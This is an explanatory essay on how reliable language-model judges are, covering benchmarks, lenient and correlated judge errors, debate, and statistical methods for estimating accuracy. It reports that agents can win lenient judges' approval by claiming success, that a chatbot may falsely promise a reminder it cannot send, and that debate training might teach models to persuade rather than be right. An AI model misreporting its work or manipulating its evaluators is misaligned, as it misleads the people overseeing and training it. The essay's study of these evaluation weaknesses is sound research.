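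Language models can follow an argument, but their marks don't always match people's. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had three LLM judges grade English learners' essays on a five-level scale. The top two levels made up 36.3% of the human marks, but no more than 4.2% of any LLM judge's marks. The LLM judges gave exactly the human mark in 14% to 30% of cases, while a single human rater matched the average of the other raters in 51%.

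Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the raters followed marking conventions that weren't in the written criteria. If so, the LLM judges predicted the raters' marks poorly but did not necessarily misjudge the essays.

### Preferences and checkable answers

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, a result that did much to make LLM judges common. It is now mainly of historical interest because GPT-4 is several generations old. The study also measured only agreement with people, so it doesn't show how often GPT-4's verdicts were correct.

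Other tests pair a right answer with a wrong one, as determined by an answer key or an automatic check. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran 21 LLM judges on both kinds of test, none of them from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. The table shows how often five of these judges chose the answer the test counts as better.

| Judge | JudgeBench (one answer is correct) | Arena-Human (visitors' votes) | HH-RLHF (crowdworkers' choices) |
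|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 93.5% | 64.0% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 90.9% | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.4% | 63.8% | 62.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 66.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 66.9% | 59.1% | 62.2% |

Kimi-K3 beats Gemma-3-27B by almost 27 points when there is a correct answer, but by less than 2 points on either set of preferences, so a developer who compared them only on preferences would hardly notice the difference.

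Preference scores stay low partly because people want different things. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of narrower questions, such as which answer was more specific. They differed mostly in how much weight they gave each quality.

In one of Cao and colleagues' cases, a user asks a chatbot for a reminder in 30 minutes to pick up milk. In one answer, the chatbot explains its limitations and offers to help set an alarm. In the other, it says, "Sure, I'll remind you". All 21 judges found the second answer more direct, and 17 found the first more open about the chatbot's limitations. Overall, the judges preferred the second by 11 to 10, and seven people preferred it by 4 to 3. If the chatbot can't send reminders, the second answer is a false promise, so the choice is partly a question of fact.

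Judges also disagreed more about factual accuracy than about most other qualities. When they chose different winners, they agreed 91.5% of the time on which answer was more harmful, but only 64.2% of the time on which was more factually accurate.

### How JudgeBench works

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, wanted pairs that a judge could not sort by style. They built 350 of them as follows:

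1. GPT-4o answered each question several times. The questions came from college-level exams, logic puzzles, maths competitions and programming contests, and all had known answers or automatic checks.
2. The researchers dropped questions that GPT-4o always got right or always got wrong.
3. A second model removed answers that had failed the automatic check only because of their formatting.
4. The researchers paired a correct answer with an incorrect one to the same question.

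Both answers in a pair come from the same model, so they tend to look alike. Each judge sees the pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. It gets credit for the pair only if it picks the correct answer both times, or once with a tie the other time. A judge that tossed a coin each time would score about 25%, while one with consistent preferences unrelated to correctness would score about 50%.

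GPT-4o scored 56.6% on the benchmark. The best judge in the original paper, OpenAI's o3-mini, scored 80.9% when it reasoned at length. Kimi-K3 scored 93.5% on a quarter of the pairs that Cao and colleagues had held back for testing, which suggests that the benchmark is now close to solved.

Tan and colleagues also asked the models to answer the questions themselves. GPT-4o got 54.6% right, close to its score as a judge. But it was better at judging maths answers than at producing them (75.0% compared with 58.9%) and worse at judging code than at writing it (59.5% compared with 73.8%), so checking an answer is not always easier than producing one.

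An LLM judge can rely on shortcuts even when a question has a known correct answer. Cao and colleagues used pairs from another benchmark, RM-Bench, in which the correct answer is plain and the wrong one is longer and more elaborately formatted. One judge, Mistral-Small-24B, chose correctly only 29.7% of the time. The researchers then trained a simple program on other pairs to weight the judge's opinions on 87 qualities, which raised the score to 94.1%.

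The procedure gave the judge no new information about the questions. Cao and colleagues note that length and formatting alone could reveal the answers. On JudgeBench, where style reveals less, the same procedure lowered the judges' average score from 73.2% to 70.9%.

### Can a judge grade a question it can't answer?

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested this in *No Free Labels*. They used 160 finance questions and 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a benchmark by Zheng and colleagues. Professionals wrote the finance questions and a reference answer for each. Six language models answered all 200 questions. Three experts marked each answer correct or incorrect, and the researchers left out the 14% of answers on which the experts reached no clear verdict. Five of the six models then served as judges.

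Without a correct reference answer, the judges agreed closely with the experts only on questions they could answer themselves. In one test, GPT-4o first wrote its own reference answer, then chose between a correct and an incorrect response. Its kappa with the experts was 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.16 on the rest. A judge that would give a wrong answer itself will tend to approve the same answer from another model.

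The researchers also varied the reference answer, using only questions that GPT-4o could answer.

| Reference answer given to the judge | Kappa with the experts |
|---|---|
| Written by a person | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o and verified as correct | 0.61 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Taken from a different question | 0.50 |
| Edited to be wrong | 0.21 |

LLM judges graded much better when they had a correct reference answer. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, could grade better with a human-written reference than GPT-4o could without one. But the experts had the same human-written answers, so some of the agreement between judges and experts may come from using the same answer key.

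The last row shows that a judge given a wrong reference answer tends to mark correct answers wrong, because it is checking whether they match the reference. Krumdick and colleagues checked the GPT-4-written reference answers that came with the 40 MT-Bench questions and found that 15 were wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning.

A correct reference may also be incomplete. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) checked 624 verdicts by a judge that saw only reference answers. The judge passed 5 wrong answers and failed 66 right ones, mostly because the reference didn't list every acceptable answer. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge given a reference but not the article it needed for checking did no better than when it had neither. It marked correct sentences as unsupported because the reference didn't mention them. Giving it both the reference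 and the article helped.

### Lenient and strict judges

Two judges with the same accuracy can make opposite mistakes. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 27 judges on AI agents that do computer tasks such as editing files or filling in web forms. Each judge read a record of the agent's screenshots, actions and reasoning, then decided whether the agent had completed its task. Three people independently labelled each of the 1,019 runs, and two senior reviewers settled any disagreements.

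The judges all tended to be lenient. They accepted failed runs far more often than they rejected successful ones, especially when the agent announced that it had finished. They relied more on the agent's account of its actions than on the screenshots. On a set of 284 difficult runs, the best judge was right less than 70% of the time and the average judge 52% of the time. The researchers drew most of that set from runs on which the human labellers had disagreed, so it isn't typical of everyday use.

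A lenient judge makes a poor training signal, since an agent can win approval by saying that it succeeded. *RUMBA* (2026), a Russian-language benchmark, classified the mistakes of two judges by hand and found that one, DeepSeek-R1, had passed 21 wrong answers and failed one correct answer. But developers can't assume that every judge is lenient, because the LLM judges that graded the learners' essays were much harsher than the human raters.

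The prompt can also change a judge's errors. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested several current judges with a basic, a short and a long prompt. The table shows their mistakes in about 1,200 verdicts. I calculated these figures from the paper's error counts and the share of errors that were lenient.

| Judge and prompt | Accuracy | Lenient errors | Strict errors |
|---|---|---|---|
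| GPT-5.6 Terra, basic | 97.4% | 22 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, short | 95.9% | 21 | 28 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, long | 93.5% | 22 | 56 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, basic | 98.1% | 19 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, short | 97.5% | 16 | 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, long | 93.7% | 22 | 54 |

The long prompt made both judges look stricter because they rejected more right answers, but it didn't help them catch more wrong ones. Gemini 3.7 Flash hardly changed, and about 97% of its errors were lenient under every prompt.

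Kappa doesn't show which way a judge errs. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) used GPT-5.4 rather than Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge AI legal research, even though Gemini's kappa with experts was slightly higher (0.726 compared with 0.715). Gemini wrongly failed more than three checklist items for each one it wrongly passed, while GPT-5.4's ratio was about 1.3 to 1. An answer had to satisfy every item to pass, so one wrongly failed item was enough to fail a good answer.

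### Do judges favour their own answers?

Zheng and colleagues suspected that LLM judges prefer text they wrote themselves. This preference is hard to measure without ground truth, since a model may choose its own answers more often because they are better.

An LLM judge can miss its own mistakes even without favouring its own writing over another model's. When Tan and colleagues built a second set of pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, that model's score as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%. Both answers in each pair were its own, so hiding the author's name from the judge wouldn't solve this problem. The pairs came from questions the model sometimes answered wrongly, and it also had trouble judging answers to those questions.

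Recent studies don't always find favouritism. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, tested five judges on an AI coach for dental hygiene students, and none met their criterion for favouring its own model family. *Legal Research Bench* reports no leniency towards models from the judge's own provider, because each judge agreed with experts least often on those models. But low agreement doesn't rule out leniency, since a judge can disagree with experts by being too generous. We would need to know whether each judge's errors on its own provider's models were too generous or too harsh.

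### Why judges make the same mistakes

*Magis-Bench* (2026), which tests AI models on the written work of court judges, used four LLM judges from three companies. The LLM judges mostly agreed, and the paper takes this as a sign that the scores capture real differences in quality. But Rao and Callison-Burch found that LLM judges' mistakes are often correlated, so the four could agree on scores that are wrong.

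Their study, run mainly in September 2026, compared LLM judges with Jev, a program that also grades answers against a list of criteria but gives only a probability for each permitted mark, with no explanation. The researchers took seven sets of answers that people had rated on scales. From each set they picked the 12 wrong marks that Jev was most confident about, 84 in all. Three LLM judges had marked the same cases, and 242 of their 252 verdicts (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong mark.

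If all the judges tend to mark low, we would expect them to repeat some of each other's mistakes. Suppose people gave an essay's grammar a 4 and Jev gave it a 3. To see how often an LLM judge would give the same wrong mark anyway, the researchers looked at its marks for other essays whose grammar people had rated 4. If it gave half of those a 3, we would expect it to repeat Jev's mistake half the time, even if the two judges' mistakes were otherwise unrelated. Across the sample, this expected rate was 50.3%. The repetition above that rate comes from judges going wrong on the same particular cases.

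The 96.0% describes only Jev's most confident errors. Across all its errors, the LLM judges repeated Jev's mark more often than expected on every set, by about 9 to 34 percentage points. Many of the errors are also debatable. On the six sets with several human raters, the raters disagreed on 62 of the 72 confident errors, so the correct mark in those cases was only their rounded average.

Still, more expensive models from the same three companies repeated 94.8% of the sampled errors, compared with an expected 52.0%. When the researchers repeated the test with another program of Jev's type, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. The researchers suggest several possible causes, including similar training data, literal reading of the criteria and a tendency to avoid top marks, but their data can't show how much each contributes.

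A panel of judges may add little, because averaging their scores can't remove the errors they share. In Rao and Callison-Burch's data, no panel that took the median mark was significantly more accurate than the best single judge. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) likewise found that a consensus of judges didn't beat its best member.

### Matching one law professor

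Eric Posner, who also ran the experiments with AI judges, has tested how well AI grades law exams. The University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?* describes how he and a research assistant had ChatGPT grade one of his contracts exams months after he had graded it himself. The two sets of grades correlated highly, although he had given the model little guidance. He and four professors from other law schools then repeated the test on exams in civil procedure, contracts, torts and corporations. The correlations were again high, and sometimes came close to those between a professor's original grades and the same professor's later regrades.

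Detailed instructions brought the AI's grades closer to the professor's. Whether that counts as success depends on what the grades are for. A professor who designs a course and tells students what matters has some authority to decide what a good answer is. A program that applies those standards as carefully to the two-hundredth exam as to the first gives students the grading they were promised. It may even be fairer than the professor, who gets tired and whose marks for early exams influence later ones.

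But Posner also says, "There isn't an objective grade", only a range of reasonable ones. A program that matches one professor has learned one choice within that range, and a colleague's might have been just as good. The instructions that bring its grades closer to the professor's can also make it worse at recognising unexpected, creative answers. If the professor undervalues such answers too, the program will agree with the professor more often while grading those answers less well.

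A high correlation also doesn't show that the AI is as strict as the professor. If the AI gave every student ten points fewer than the professor did, the correlation would be perfect. This difference wouldn't matter in a course that grades students by rank, but it would in an exam with a pass mark.

To test whether the AI removes some of the professor's inconsistency, the professor could regrade the exams without seeing the first grades. If the AI's grades predicted the second set better than the professor's own first grades did, the AI would have captured the professor's usual standard with less noise, as Goldberg's models did with clinicians. Testing whether that standard was a good one would also require other professors to grade the same exams without knowing either set of grades.

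LLM judges can also disagree with human graders in law. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) had language models attempt Poland's qualifying exam for the body that hears disputes over public contracts. When another language model graded the answers, its marks differed substantially from the human examiners'.

Posner suggests using AI to flag exams where its grade and the professor's are far apart, so that the professor can recheck them. This would catch some errors with little extra work, but it would miss every exam that both had misjudged in the same way.

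### What a validation study should report

Before a developer treats agreement with people as evidence of accuracy, a study of an LLM judge needs to answer several questions:

- **Where did the correct answers come from?** DeShong and colleagues propose that experts grade independently and never see the judge's scores. The study should also say how often the experts agree with one another. Farinas, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Unjamming Deferrals*, had three people rate a university chatbot. They gave identical scores for 90% of answers on whether the university's documents supported them, but for only 56% on whether they were correct. GPT-5.4 was more generous than the raters on correctness, and with so much disagreement among them it is hard to say who was right.
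- **Which way does the judge err?** The study should count wrong answers passed and right answers failed separately.
- **How does it do on questions it can't answer itself?** A good average can hide failure on the hardest questions, where developers may most need help.
- **How well would a rule do that never reads the answers?** On one of Rao and Callison-Burch's sets, fixed marks that ignored the answers matched people 60.0% of the time. The three main LLM judges managed between 39% and 55%.
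- **Are the test cases like the ones the judge will grade later?** A grader tested on students' essays may fail on BABEL's, and a judge tested on one version of an agent may make different mistakes on the next. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) studies this second problem.
- **Which verdicts are missing?** In that study, Claude Opus 5.5 stopped returning verdicts after 7,653 of 8,750 software-engineering cases, and Gemini's first 15 failures came from just nine problems. If a judge fails to answer the harder cases, its accuracy on the remaining ones will look too high.

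All of this requires some ground-truth labels, which cost money. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no method of correcting its verdicts can reduce the number of these labels needed by more than half.

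## How can a system be made to aim at the correct answer?

The school could keep its program from learning the physics teacher's blind spot by training it on an answer key instead of the teacher's marks. Developers do something similar for programming and mathematics, where a computer can check an answer without relying on anyone's opinion. Most other questions have no answer key, so developers can try to get better verdicts, estimate each evaluator's error rate, ask evaluators for more than a verdict, or use a few correct labels to adjust many doubtful ones.

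### Training on answers a computer can check

In this kind of training, a model writes many answers to a problem, a program checks each one, and the model is trained to write more answers like those that passed. For a programming task, the program runs the code on test inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. For a maths question, it compares the final number with a known one. A model can also write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and software checks whether every step follows from earlier ones.

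Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that models trained with current methods rival the best humans at tasks a program can check, but lag behind in creative writing and experimental design. A check also helps choose among answers a model has already written. In the maths test by Afrin and Shihab, replacing the average score of five evaluators with a perfect check would have raised the share of problems solved from 10% to about 37%.

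Tests can pass faulty code if they cover too few inputs, as happened when Wen and colleagues based each program's reward on only the two simplest tests. Tests can also fail good code. Elasky and colleagues audited BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, and changed the description or the tests in 768 of them. One description implied that a series from January 1 to January 10 should have ten entries, but the test required nine. Another test required three files with the same name in one folder, which no file system allows. Training on such tests would penalise programs that do what the description asks.

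A check on the final answer also ignores how the model reached it. Elasky and colleagues describe a maths problem where the model gave the right number but never justified the main step. A formal proof avoids this gap, but proof-checking software only checks the proof against the theorem that someone wrote down. If that person left out a condition, the software will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

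### More time, more expertise and clearer questions

When no program can check the answer, a developer can hire experts and give them time. *EuroExec* (2026), which tests language models on business decisions, calls human evaluation the best way to assess open-ended work, but says that a second group of experts would produce different numbers and that testing each new model gets harder as the organisation loses access to the original group. Extra time won't help with raters who knowingly prefer a flattering falsehood.

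A written rubric replaces one broad question with several narrow ones. Cao and colleagues found that LLM judges that choose different winners still agree on most narrower questions, so a rubric should make verdicts steadier. But someone has to decide how much each criterion counts, and the rubric may leave out something important. An LLM judge can also do its own checks before ruling, instead of relying only on the material it receives. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys systems that do this.

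AI models can also help by writing critiques. Elasky and colleagues cite experiments in which such critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the models sometimes reported flaws that weren't there. Larger models wrote better critiques, but their own answers were also harder to criticise.

### Debate

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having AI systems argue in front of a judge who knows less than they do. A judge who can't find the flaw in an answer may still be able to confirm it once the opposing system points it out.

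Elasky and colleagues tested a version of this. A strong model, the *proposer*, solves a problem and defends its answer. A second copy of that model, the *critic*, says whether it agrees and why. A weaker model then judges whether the answer is correct. In the comparison condition, called *consultancy*, the judge is given only the proposer's answer and defense. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 puzzles that require inferring a rule from example grids. Hidden tests and an answer key determined which answers were correct.

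The table shows the change in the judge's F1 score, out of 100. The score is averaged over right and wrong answers, so a judge who accepts everything scores badly.

| Strong model and judge | Task | Change in score with debate | Wrong answers the judge endorsed, as a share of all cases (consultancy → debate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 16.0% → 8.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 18.3% → 8.3% |
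| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 27.7% → 18.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (not significant) | 13.5% → 13.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) | 13.3% → 14.9% |

Most of the judges' errors were endorsements of wrong answers. The researchers tested each pair of models in four formats, and these endorsements made up at least 70% of the errors in 14 of the 20 combinations. The researchers consider this the worse kind of error for training because it rewards a bad answer, whereas rejecting a good answer only withholds a reward. Where debate helped, it mainly reduced these endorsements.

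Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. Neither was true of the last two pairs. When the gpt-oss judge reached a correct verdict without a critic, it had done its own checking 67–82% of the time. With a critic, that fell to 16–31%. (These figures come from a language model that reviewed the transcripts, and no person verified its labels.)

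In one task, the proposer's code printed 4 instead of 1 for an input of 0. The critic pointed out that the code failed on this input but misstated its output. The gpt-oss judge wrongly replied that the code had a special rule for 0, and passed the answer with 99% confidence.

The critic's opening statement provided nearly all of the benefit. With the first pair in the table, the judge scored 85 after reading only that statement and 83 after a full debate, so a developer could skip the rebuttals. The critic also mattered less when the judge was stronger. When the researchers replaced that judge with a model as large as the debaters, the score under consultancy rose from 69 to 81, and the advantage of debate shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3.

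Strict instructions sometimes made the judge worse. The original prompt required it to trace an example by hand, to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to name a specific input on which the code failed before rejecting it. The judge sometimes invented such failures in correct code. Removing these instructions, along with one to lean towards "correct" when in doubt, raised the smaller judge's consultancy score from 69 to 77. This halved the measured benefit of debate, to 7.3 points.

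Earlier results were mixed too. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate helped judges who couldn't see the passage a question was about, since the debaters could quote from it. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that one or two rounds of debate didn't help people answer hard reading questions. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found little or no benefit when weak judges could see the same material as the debaters. Some of these experiments compared debate with a single adviser who had to defend an assigned answer, even a wrong one, which makes debate look better.

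Five pairs of models are too few to confirm the two conditions, which the researchers identified from the same data. They also measured how well judges labelled answers but did not train a model on those labels. A model trained to win debates might learn to persuade judges who don't check. Suttle and Lillis found that the more skilled advocate often won whichever side it argued.

### Estimating each evaluator's error rate

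In 1979 A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a way to estimate evaluators' error rates without knowing any correct answers. It takes four steps:

1. Treat the majority verdict in each case as a provisional answer.
2. Estimate how often each evaluator departs from the provisional answers.
3. Recalculate the answers, giving more weight to evaluators who seem to make fewer errors.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

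An example with three raters shows why this can work. Suppose rater A answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and B and C each answer 70% correctly. Suppose also that their errors are independent and equally common whether the correct answer is yes or no. Nobody knows these accuracies, but anyone can count how often the raters agree. A and B agree 66% of the time, because they are both right 63% of the time and both wrong 3% of the time. A and C also agree 66% of the time, and B and C agree 58% of the time.

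For each rater, let *c* be twice the accuracy minus 1. Then for any two raters

2 × agreement − 1 = *c*₁ × *c*₂

The three agreement rates give products of 0.32 for A and B, 0.32 for A and C, and 0.16 for B and C. Multiplying the two products that involve A and dividing by the third gives the square of A's *c*, which is 0.32 × 0.32 / 0.16 = 0.64. If we assume that the raters do better than chance, A's *c* is 0.8 rather than −0.8, and A's accuracy is 90%. The same calculation gives 70% for B and C. A majority vote would be right about 87% of the time, but the weighted vote always follows A, so it is right 90% of the time.

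Now suppose B and C make exactly the same mistakes, perhaps because both trust confident prose. They always agree with each other, and each still agrees with A 66% of the time. The calculation now puts B and C at 100% accuracy and A at 66%, so the weighted vote follows B and C and is right only 70% of the time. If all three raters share a mistake, it can't be detected from their verdicts.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested the method on nine LLM judges from seven model families. For MNLI and SNLI, the judges decided whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For AlphaNLI, they chose the better explanation of a story, and for RewardBench, the better of two chatbot answers.

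| Share of answers correct | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid and Skene's method | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Majority vote, if errors were independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

The judges' errors were so similar that the panel was worth only about two independent votes. On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time. The first three tests define the correct answer as the majority verdict of 100 people, so part of the gap may come from questions that people find ambiguous. But the judges also made similar errors on RewardBench, which has fixed answers.

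The method may help only a little even when its assumptions are reasonable. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) cites earlier studies in which a plain majority vote did better for groups of 10 to 20 fairly accurate annotators.

### Asking evaluators what others will say

Paying raters for matching the majority, even if meant to reward careful work, rewards them for guessing the consensus. Suppose a rater knows that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania but expects 70% of the others to say Philadelphia. If each match pays a dollar, she expects to earn 30 cents by answering Harrisburg and 70 cents by answering Philadelphia. Training a reward model on raters' choices similarly rewards it for predicting those choices.

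Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, ask people for their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer. The method then selects the *surprisingly popular* answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

The researchers asked, among other things, whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people said yes, because it is a large, famous city there. In the researchers' simplified model, scaled here to 21 people, 20 would vote yes if Philadelphia were the capital. Because it isn't, a few more people know better, and only 14 vote yes. Everyone in the model knows both figures but doesn't know which situation they are in.

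The 14 people who vote yes think they have a two-thirds chance of being right, so they predict ⅔ × 20 + ⅓ × 14 = 18 yes votes. The 7 who vote no put the chance that Philadelphia is the capital at one in six, so they predict ⅙ × 20 + ⅚ × 14 = 15. The average prediction is 17 yes votes and 4 no votes. The actual count is 14 to 7, so the correct answer, "no", is surprisingly popular.

This works because every prediction lies between 14 and 20, while the actual count is 14. As long as people think Philadelphia might be the capital, they will predict too many yes votes.

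Weighting votes by confidence would not have helped. The researchers made a similar model for whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is. The two models have identical votes and confidence levels and differ only in their predictions.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| People who vote yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters in their answer | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters in their answer | 83% | 83% |
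| Average prediction of yes votes | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No (correct) | Yes (correct) |

The predictions supply information that the votes lack, because people who know an obscure fact often also know that it is obscure. Prelec told Scientific American that the model behind the method attributes a crowd's errors to unevenly spread evidence rather than noise.

Across 490 questions, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% on state capitals and 14% on general knowledge. It also helped with art prices. Professionals shown a $100,000 work had about a 30% chance of recognising that it was worth more than $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The method needed only about 25% of the votes to classify a work as expensive.

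The method fails if nobody in the group has the relevant evidence. It also depends on people having some idea of what others think. In an article from MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, the economist Aurélien Baillon points out that if everyone predicts an even split, the surprisingly popular answer is just the majority's. This may explain the weaker result on general knowledge questions, 81% of which had an average prediction between 40% and 60%.

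People could also give false predictions to help their preferred answer win. To discourage this, Prelec and colleagues suggest a payment rule called the Bayesian truth serum, which pays for accurate predictions and for answers that are more popular than predicted. In the Philadelphia example, it would reward a no vote and penalise a yes vote.

Choosing the surprisingly popular answer doesn't seem to make language models more accurate. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, asked five open-weight models each yes-or-no question 25 times and combined the 125 answers in five ways, including this one. None was consistently more accurate than a single answer. On a small set of expert-level questions, choosing the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time.

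The models were better at predicting one another's answers than at finding the truth, but the group rarely included a minority that knew the answer and expected to be outvoted. Shared knowledge doesn't fully explain the models' similarity, because some pairs agreed more often than they would by chance even when the researchers showed them random characters and told them to pick A, B, C or D.

### Combining many verdicts with a few correct labels

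An LLM judge can rank models in the wrong order even if it is usually right. Suppose a judge has the correct answer to 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions and the wrong answer to the other 20. Model X gets the 80 right and 5 of the others, while model Y gets the 80 right and 15 of the others. On those 20 questions, the judge marks correct answers wrong and wrong answers correct, so it gives X 95 and Y 85. Their true scores are 85 and 95.

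*Prediction-powered inference*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced under that name in 2023, corrects such scores with a small random sample of correct labels:

estimated accuracy = judge's pass rate on many answers + (true accuracy − judge's pass rate) on the sample

Suppose a judge passes 80% of a model's 10,000 answers. Experts then label another 200 and find 140 correct. The judge passes 164 of the 200, because it passes 28 wrong answers and fails 4 correct ones. Its pass rate on this sample is 82%, which is 12 points above the true accuracy of 70%, so the developer subtracts 12 points from 80% and estimates the model's accuracy at 68%.

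The experts' labels alone would give an estimate of 70% with a standard error of 3.2 points. The combined estimate has a standard error of 2.7 points, which would otherwise take about 280 expert labels. The judge's 10,000 verdicts therefore reduce the error as much as about 80 more expert labels would.

Because the developer measures the judge's errors separately for each model, the correction doesn't require those errors to be random or the judge to treat every model alike. But it only improves the estimate of an average. It doesn't show which of the other 10,000 answers the judge got wrong, so it can help a developer choose between models but can't provide a correct reward for each answer.

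Florian Dorner, Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt work out how many labels a judge can save in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. If *ρ* is the correlation between the judge's pass-or-fail verdicts and the correct ones, the judge can reduce the number of labels needed by a factor of at most

1 / (1 − *ρ*²)

They prove that *ρ*² is at most one half if the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the model's answers. The factor is then at most 2, however many verdicts the judge gives, so the judge can save at most half of the labels.

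Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right and the judge makes 100 mistakes. At best, the judge fails all 100 wrong answers and also 100 right ones. Half of the answers it fails are correct, but it can still cut the number of labels needed by a factor of 1.8. A judge that passes everything also makes 100 mistakes but saves no labels. Both judges are right 90% of the time, so accuracy alone doesn't show how useful a judge is.

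In tests on existing benchmarks, the largest possible reduction in the labels needed stayed below a factor of 2, except when leading models judged a much weaker one. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of pass-or-fail verdicts helped a little. The limit is less strict when judging is easier than answering. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could reduce the labels needed by a factor of up to 4. The proof also applies to human evaluators, such as crowdworkers who are less accurate than the model they grade.

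### Questions with no independent check

There is no answer key for whether a paper deserves publication or a driver took reasonable care. A program can still check parts of the work, such as whether a cited case exists or a table's figures add up. But if developers reward only those parts, training may not improve the rest, as in the example of the writer scored only on polish.

A critic can help a judge examine the parts that no program can check. Elasky and colleagues suggest that debate could reveal a hidden assumption in a research proposal or a confounding factor in an experiment. They haven't tested this, and their results give a reason for caution. A developer can measure whether the critic is better than the judge on a programming task, but making that comparison on a research proposal requires correct answers that the developer doesn't have.

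Dawid and Skene's method can show which evaluators disagree with the others, and a developer can then ask those evaluators why. The method can't distinguish a careless rater from the only expert in the group, since both often disagree with everyone else.

Prelec and colleagues propose their method for questions of artistic merit and for legal or historical disputes, because it needs neither an answer key nor a record of past questions. But they tested it only on questions with known answers, so its accuracy on such disputes is unknown. The method also requires that some people have better evidence than others. If two groups of reviewers have read the same paper and value different things, there is no particular reason to think the surprisingly popular view is correct.

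Prediction-powered inference needs labels, and a developer without ground truth could use the verdicts of a careful expert panel. The result would estimate how often the panel would approve of the model's answers if it read them all. This estimate is more useful than the judge's own pass rate if the panel's verdicts are better than the judge's, but it will still include any error the panel usually makes.
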